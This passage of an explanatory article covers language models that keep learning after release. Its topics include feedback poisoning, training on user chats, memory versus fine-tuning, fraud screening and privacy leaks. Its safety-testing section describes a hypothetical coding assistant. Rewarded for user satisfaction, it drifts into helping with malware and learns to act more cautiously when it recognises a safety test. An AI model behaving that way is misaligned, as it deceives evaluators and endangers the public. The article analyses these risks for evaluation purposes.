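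In NIST's older examples of poisoning, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot, many outsiders caused visible damage within hours. A false belief about one narrow subject is harder to notice. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting how much one account contributes to an update, as Google's keyboard does for each phone, though a person with a thousand accounts could contribute a thousand times as much. They can also check what the model learned from an update about subjects that drew unusual voting.

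Another approach is to keep each person's feedback separate. *UPSHIFT* (2026) turns a user's reactions into a direction, which is a list of numbers averaged over the user's past sessions. When the user asks something new, the system adds a scaled copy of the direction to the signals inside a frozen language model, which shifts the answer towards that user's tastes. The shared parameters never change, so a dishonest user can distort only their own answers. However, one user's useful correction doesn't help anyone else, and the assistant could still become more flattering to someone who rewards flattery.

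### Whose conversations the companies use

Training on users' reactions requires the conversations they reacted to. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that, as of September 2026, most major chatbots trained on consumers' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) says that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI collect conversations to improve their responses. People may also read some of these conversations, according to *Stop ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from using your chats for AI training* (Komando, 2026).

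Users can usually opt out in the settings. In ChatGPT, they can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls or file a request through OpenAI's privacy portal, and OpenAI says either is enough. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) points out that opting out doesn't affect data the company has already used. In an online discussion that September, some users reported that the switch had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, while several in the EU said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. By default, it does not train on data from business customers or from developers who connect their own software to its models.

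ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store conversations for different periods and let users delete past chats, but that the companies may keep flagged conversations longer for legal reasons. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC that outsiders know very little about what the companies remove from the data before training. She advises people to remove personal details from medical files before uploading them and to use temporary chats, which companies may use less for training.

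Code can be as sensitive as a private conversation because it may contain passwords and trade secrets. In July 2026, a security researcher found that SpaceX's command-line tool, the original Grok Build, was uploading users' entire code repositories. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes from a 12-gigabyte repository for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The uploads included keys that the owner had deleted long before but that remained in the repository's history. Switching off the setting for improving the model did not stop the uploads. SpaceX then stopped them with a switch on its own servers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete everything already uploaded, but outsiders could not verify the deletion.

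SpaceX said that it kept no code from business teams with a "zero data retention" arrangement, and that other users could run a command to turn off retention and delete earlier data. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) reports the researcher's objection that the command controls what the company keeps but does not stop the tool from sending data. The case concerned the command-line tool, before it shared a name with Cursor's editor. During the purchase, Cursor's engineers also investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

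Neither of Cursor's posts mentions differential privacy, and adding it at Composer's pace would be difficult. A new version every five hours makes about 1,750 versions a year. If the same programmers contributed to every version, and each update had the privacy budget of Google's newest English keyboard model (ρ = 0.215), the yearly total would be about 377, which is too high to guarantee meaningful privacy. Keeping the yearly total at 0.215 would require about 42 times as much noise in every update. Cursor's users have some practical protection, since each update averages over billions of tokens and the editor shows code but not the probabilities that the strongest privacy attacks need.

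### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety test results for one version of a model may not apply after an update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's safety training as well as its knowledge, so an update that makes the model better at its task can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

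The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software when testers examine it. Afterwards, some users object to refusals, saying that they are security professionals who need the help for their work. Some of them are, but many of the others who object are just annoyed developers. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant gradually learns to give in after an objection. Six months later it may help with requests it used to refuse, although nobody attacked it. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than with real users, which would make repeated testing less informative. Similarly, in the GPT-4o update, a reward for user satisfaction weakened a restraint that OpenAI had trained into the model.

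The essay, published in January 2026, says that large chat models do not yet learn continuously and that this is probably still far off. Composer falls between the two cases. Each version is frozen while people use it, and Cursor tests it before release, but the tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle. That is enough time for automated tests, but not for expert testers, like those who sensed that something was off with GPT-4o, to spend days looking for unexpected behaviour.

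Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a developer tests refusals with 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 95% of them. Chance alone makes the measured difference between two versions vary by about one percentage point. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.2 points, the drop will be too small to notice in any single comparison, but after a week of updates every five hours, the rate will have fallen by almost seven points. The developer can detect this with little extra work by also comparing each new version with a fixed reference version.

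Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in n independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such tests, that means up to about 3,000 failures in a million conversations. A developer that releases one version a year can run many more tests per version than one that releases 1,750.

OpenAI found that testing the parts of an update separately isn't enough. Five optional changes can combine in 32 ways, and a combination may behave badly even if each change looks harmless alone. A developer has to test the exact combination it releases, but not all 32.

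The Oxford essay suggests several other safeguards. A rule could require a full new test whenever a model moves more than a set distance from the version that passed, much as medical regulators approve limits on change in advance. That distance is hard to measure, because a small change in the parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. Developers could also log what each update taught the model, so that investigators could trace a later fault. A further proposal is to check inside the model whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still intact, which could be faster than testing thousands of prompts. However, researchers have mostly developed such methods on frozen models.

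The most direct safeguard would be to freeze the parts of the model that handle safety and let only the others learn. Hearing aids already combine a fixed filter with an adaptive one, but engineers know which sound path each filter represents. In a large language model, nobody yet knows how to separate the parameters behind refusals from the rest.

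## Language models with fixed parameters and an updated memory

Most chat assistants keep their parameters frozen between releases but change what the model reads before it answers. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, when Anthropic's assistant Claude seems to remember a user, the software has stored information from earlier chats in a separate database that Claude can consult like an attached file. A developer can add or remove facts in such a database without training the model. But the model has to reread a fact each time it needs it, which takes time and costs money.

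### From a stored note to an answer

A typical system works like this:

1. After a conversation, the software saves a short note, such as "allergic to peanuts". A company can also load its own documents into the database.
2. When the user asks something, the software searches the database for the most relevant entries.
3. It places those entries in the prompt, along with the developer's standing instructions and the question.
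4. The model reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time.
5. The parameters stay the same, so the next request starts again from step 2.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a store of text and adds the results to the prompt. Researchers at Meta introduced it in 2020, and chat assistants use it whenever they search the web. Its weak point is that the search can miss relevant text. If the software doesn't connect a request for a satay recipe with the note about peanuts, the note isn't added to the prompt. Some systems avoid this by including every note, which makes the prompt longer.

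Long prompts take a long time to process because attention, the part of the network that compares each token with all the earlier ones, does roughly four times as much work when the prompt doubles in length. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a method that reduces this work without changing any parameters. Some layers compare each token with only selected parts of the prompt. Those layers ran 3.9 to 4.3 times faster, but the whole model processed prompts of 256,000 to a million tokens only 1.5 to 2 times faster because the other layers were unchanged.

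### The price of rereading

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, list Anthropic's Sonnet models at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Suppose a shop's support assistant reads 5,000 tokens of product rules and 1,000 tokens of other text for each request, then writes 300 tokens. The rules cost 1.5 cents, the other text 0.3 cents and the answer 0.45 cents. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop pays $150 a day for the rules alone. Providers often discount text that repeats at the start of every prompt, which would reduce this bill.

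The shop could instead train the rules into a smaller model of its own. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), one round of training an eight-billion-parameter model on 500 examples took at most an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the round costs up to $24, as much as rereading the rules 1,600 times, a number the shop would reach in less than four hours.

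The shop would then have to run the model, and Tan and colleagues estimate that one processor able to serve a model of about this size costs $34 to $81 a day. The whole Sonnet bill is 2.25 cents a request, so even at the lower figure, the notes would be cheaper for a shop with fewer than about 1,500 requests a day. The shop would also have to write the examples, test the new version, and repeat the work when the rules changed, whereas editing a note costs almost nothing. This comparison assumes that the smaller model answers as well as Sonnet and that training teaches it the rules, which training often failed to do in the tests below.

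### Different changes favour different methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026, compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, an open model. The model met new data in stages. After each stage, the researchers applied an update and tested the result on past and future stages too. The methods fall into four families:

- **Prompt methods** leave the parameters alone. GEPA rewrites the instructions, tries the new versions on a few examples and keeps the best. ACE maintains a playbook of notes, adding and dropping entries.
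- **Supervised training** changes all the parameters. SFT trains the model to reproduce correct answers. SDFT also pulls it towards the answers of its own previous version, to limit forgetting.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards good answers. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers from the previous version.
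- **Context compression** condenses text. Cartridges trains a small component on the documents, which the frozen model loads before each question. In-Place TTT, from *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), changes some parameters while the model reads an input.

No method did best on every kind of change:

| What changed | Test | Strongest result | Where other methods failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Software tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the untrained model on all three | GEPA raised its finance accuracy by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
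| Facts | Wikipedia edits from November 2025 to February 2026 | GRPO gained up to 6.2 points on changed facts and kept the unchanged ones | GEPA learned more changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
| A slow, noisy trend | Whether a share price rises in the 30 days after the annual report, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT reached about 62% on future years, from a start near 50% | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years |
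| The agent's own surroundings | Chains of linked tasks in a copy of Gmail | On three-step chains, ACE rose from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT from zero to 40.0% | Every system was near zero on ten-step chains |

The evidence for some of these winners is weak. The Wikipedia test had 50 changed facts per stage, so each was worth two points, and GRPO's average gain over the whole series was 1.6 points. The share-price test had 50 reports per year, so the standard error for one year's accuracy is about seven points. Cartridges was steadier than SDFT, scoring 55% to 58% on past and future years throughout.

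In the main Wikipedia test, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because pulling the model towards its old answers corrupted those facts. But many of the edits in the data only changed formatting. When the researchers removed those edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT neither learned the new facts nor damaged the unchanged ones. GRPO and SDPO still reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's untrained baseline, so reinforcement learning kept a small advantage.

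The Gmail results don't show whether notes or training works better, because ACE ran on a model four times the size of the one SFT trained. SFT also learned from more than 1,200 successful runs by a larger model on three-step chains, while ACE built its playbook from about 30 chains.

The paper concludes that prompt methods alone are insufficient for most kinds of change. That is fair for GEPA and ACE, which put the same text before every question, but the comparison didn't include a method that looks up the relevant entry in a database for each question. At about 20 tokens each, 500 changed facts would take 10,000 tokens, so a developer could even put all of them in the prompt, for 3 cents a question at Sonnet's price.

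### Fraud rules revised once a week

SR-Fraud, which Tan and colleagues built at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, keeps its memory as a short list of tested rules. A conventional model screens all payments, and the language model would review only the risky or ambiguous ones:

1. The frozen language model reads the payment, up to 15 of the customer's recent transactions and a summary of their timing and amounts. It gives a risk level from 1 to 5, and a level of 4 or 5 blocks the payment.
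2. Ordinary software applies the rules, which can block a payment at level 3 or release one at level 4.
3. Once a week, away from live payments, a language model studies past errors and suggests conditions for new rules. It sees outcomes only after a two-week delay, because fraud often comes to light when a customer disputes a charge.
4. A program tests each suggestion on past payments. To accept a blocking rule, it requires that the lower confidence bound on the rule's precision exceed 1.15 times the precision of the language model alone. It adds at most five blocking rules a week and retires those that stop working.

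Nobody finds out whether blocked payments were fraudulent, which leaves the same gap in the data as unpatrolled streets do. To judge which level 4 payments are safe to release, the program uses level 3 payments that went through as a stand-in. This works fairly well, though the system would have caught 2.7 percentage points more of the fraud with the true outcomes.

Tan and colleagues replayed 16,140 payments from nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent. They kept every fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments, so the block rates below don't apply to live traffic. Coinbase doesn't publish absolute accuracy, so the table shows percentage-point differences from a CatBoost decision-tree model that was trained once. The language model is Sonnet 4.6.

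| System | F1 | Fraud caught, by value | Payments blocked | P90 latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained once | 0 | 0 | 5.00% | Under 0.1 s |
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +4.2 | +3.9 | 5.00% | Under 0.1 s |
| Language model, no rules | +1.8 | −7.6 | 5.97% | 2.02 s |
| Language model, untested written memory | −3.9 | +26.1 | 14.80% | 2.85 s |
| SR-Fraud | +8.0 | +11.7 | 6.08% | 2.03 s |

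The untested memory was a free-text document that the model rewrote each week. With it, the model caught the most fraud by value because it blocked so many payments. The tested rules hardly changed the block rate and added almost no delay. Letting the model reason at length before each decision would have taken a median of 47.3 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds.

Most of the improvement came from rules written before the nine weeks began. With weekly revision, the rules raised F1 by 6.2 points and the value of fraud caught by 19.3 points over the model without rules. Keeping the initial rules fixed would have reduced those gains by only 0.4 and 4.3 points. Weekly revision added more with another model, Opus 4.5, raising F1 by 2.4 points and the value of fraud caught by 11.2 points.

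SR-Fraud's lead over monthly retraining is also uncertain. When Tan and colleagues set both systems to block the same number of payments, SR-Fraud's F1 score was 3.3 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 8.4. A company whose customers have little history could reasonably choose the retrained CatBoost, which returns results at least 20 times faster.

During a sudden attack in week eight, the language model without rules caught 38.4 percentage points more of the 206 frauds than the original CatBoost did, while monthly retraining added only 9.2. The rules could not have reflected the attack, because its outcomes arrived after the test ended. The frozen model detected it from each customer's recent transactions, which the software updated with every payment.

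Tan and colleagues also trained a nine-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 past payments. Without using any rules, it detected fraud about as well as SR-Fraud, and it answered 90% of requests within 0.94 seconds. Running it costs $34 a day on a reserved processor, while 10,000 calls to Sonnet would cost about $182. However, the model must be retrained to detect a new kind of fraud, whereas SR-Fraud needs only a new rule.

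### Parameters that change during one long input

Test-time training for language models turns the text itself into training data. As the model reads, it predicts each next token, measures its error and updates some of its parameters, so that information from earlier pages stays in the parameters instead of in a growing list of tokens to reread. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used this procedure:

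1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens. It can look back directly only at the latest 8,000 or so.
2. It computes the loss ℓ on those tokens and takes one training step: W ← W − η·∇ℓ(W), where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is averaged over the tokens.
3. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new parameters.

Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a frozen layer that preserves what the model learned before release. The starting parameters also need preparation, since updating from ordinary ones barely helped in an early experiment with a very simple network. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the updates during the original training and adjusted the starting parameters to lower the error after updating.

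Each token takes the same time to read however long the text is. At 128,000 tokens, a three-billion-parameter model read 2.7 times faster than one with ordinary attention and predicted the text slightly better. However, training such a model on 8,000-token texts, the length developers usually use for most training, took 3.4 times as long as training an ordinary model.

The method also loses exact details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of text, a model with ordinary attention found it 99% of the time, and their model found it 6% of the time. The last 8,000 tokens, which their model can still read directly, are about 6% of the text, so it apparently found the key only when it was there. Compression discards details that look irrelevant, so it could easily lose a user's allergy mentioned in a long conversation about holidays, whereas a written note would keep it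 word for word.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* keeps ordinary attention and adds parameter updates to improve accuracy rather than speed. On a standard set of long-text tests, it raised a four-billion-parameter model's score at 128,000 tokens from 74.8% to 77.0%. The parameters return to their original values at the end of each document, so the model carries nothing from one user's text to another's.

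The gain nearly disappeared on records of real use. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, tested the method on 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens each, and accuracy rose only from 33.4% to 33.6%. Every passage updated the parameters with equal strength, so irrelevant chat diluted the effect of the few lines that contained the answer. Accuracy rose to 37.8% when Wu and colleagues strengthened the updates from passages with the answer, and fell as low as 29.6% when they strengthened updates from the other passages.

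*Select-TTT* estimates which passages matter from how strongly the model's internal signals at each passage predict the words of the question. It scales the parameter updates accordingly, which takes little extra computation. Its accuracy was 37.4%, with about 20 more correct answers than the frozen model. Because the scaling depends on the question, a second question about the same history requires a new set of updates. Searching stored notes also starts from the question, but it leaves the parameters unchanged.

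### Private facts in notes and in parameters

A user's notes are easier to inspect and delete than a fact trained into shared parameters, which can appear in anyone's session. The notes can also stay out of other people's prompts. According to *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), models can reproduce parts of their training data when a prompt resembles it, and larger models do so more readily. Birthdays, email addresses and home addresses were especially likely to leak.

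Stored notes can also leak private information, because an assistant may use a private memory in a message meant for someone else. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether models bring stored memories into unrelated tasks, and found that medical details leaked most often, including into professional settings. Family matters also leaked often, and financial details slightly less often. Thematic bridging was the most common kind of failure, but its leakage rate of 47.4% was low compared with the other kinds.

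A model's answer can reveal a stored memory without repeating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) put a random selection of 15 facts about a user, such as a pregnancy, into the prompt and tested whether the output revealed which ones were there. The output could reveal them because the facts changed the wording of answers about other things. A filter that searches the output for the facts themselves would miss this.

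Memory can also change what people reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that agents with a memory eventually leaked more about their users than agents without one. This held for all four models tested, and the gap generally widened over more sessions. The later difference came from what users said rather than how much. In a pilot with eight people, the researchers could infer more personal attributes about every participant when memory was on, although they had told participants not to state any. Filtering reduced the leaks but lowered the quality of the help.

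A model that keeps stored notes private while frozen can stop doing so after further training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) tested models on invented profiles with more than 100 facts each and tasks such as writing to a landlord. After fine-tuning meant only to make it more helpful, a model could start revealing private matters unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The fine-tuning data was harmless, so checking it for personal information would not have prevented the leaks.

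Giving a model the wrong person's history can be worse than giving it none. When Tan and colleagues gave their fraud model another customer's history, it blocked 60.6% of payments. It blocked 4.5% with the right history and 1.9% with none.

### Whether notes are enough

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models' inability to keep learning is a major bottleneck to general intelligence that developers won't remove within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. The publication Transformer compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on tattooed reminders. Such a model can look up what went wrong last time, but it doesn't become more skilled. Tandon and colleagues similarly observe that people keep the intuition from a lecture long after they have forgotten the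 words.

Others expect frozen models with good workarounds to be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models would transform the world even if they never learned as humans do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem is real but may be easier than it looks.

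A direct test in November 2026 favoured notes, but also gave some support to Patel's view. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-billion-parameter agent 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, simulated everyday apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent did the tasks in each setting one after another, and the researchers scored each attempt before the agent could learn from it.

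| What carried over between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Parameters updated with GRPO | 37.0% |
| Records of past attempts in the prompt | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The last two rows use the best of four rules for choosing which attempts to keep, which stores only successful ones until the space runs out. Parameter updates matched or slightly beat the records only in the database setting, which had twice as many tasks as the others, so training may catch up as experience accumulates. But a version of SDPO that trains the model to imitate what it would write after seeing feedback scored 27.1%, below the frozen agent.

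These results seem to contradict the July comparison, where prompt methods often did badly, but in that comparison the subject or the facts changed between stages. Here, every task in a setting shared the same code, apps or tables. A record of how an app works is still useful for the next task in that app, whereas finance instructions are of little use for biology.

Using the records made the agent more efficient, because it spent fewer steps looking things up, but it also increasingly submitted answers on the database tasks without running a query to check them. Adding GRPO restored the checks and kept the efficiency. This supports Patel's view that some skills depend on training, although the gain over the best records alone was only 2.2 points, with standard errors of about one point on each figure. Training also required 16 attempts at every task in each round.

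A developer could record daily changes in notes and occasionally train the most useful notes into the parameters. *Cortex* (2026) calls this consolidation, and counts it as successful only if the model keeps the new ability after the notes are removed and does not lose unrelated abilities. The developer would then have to repeat the safety tests on the new version, as after any other update to the parameters.
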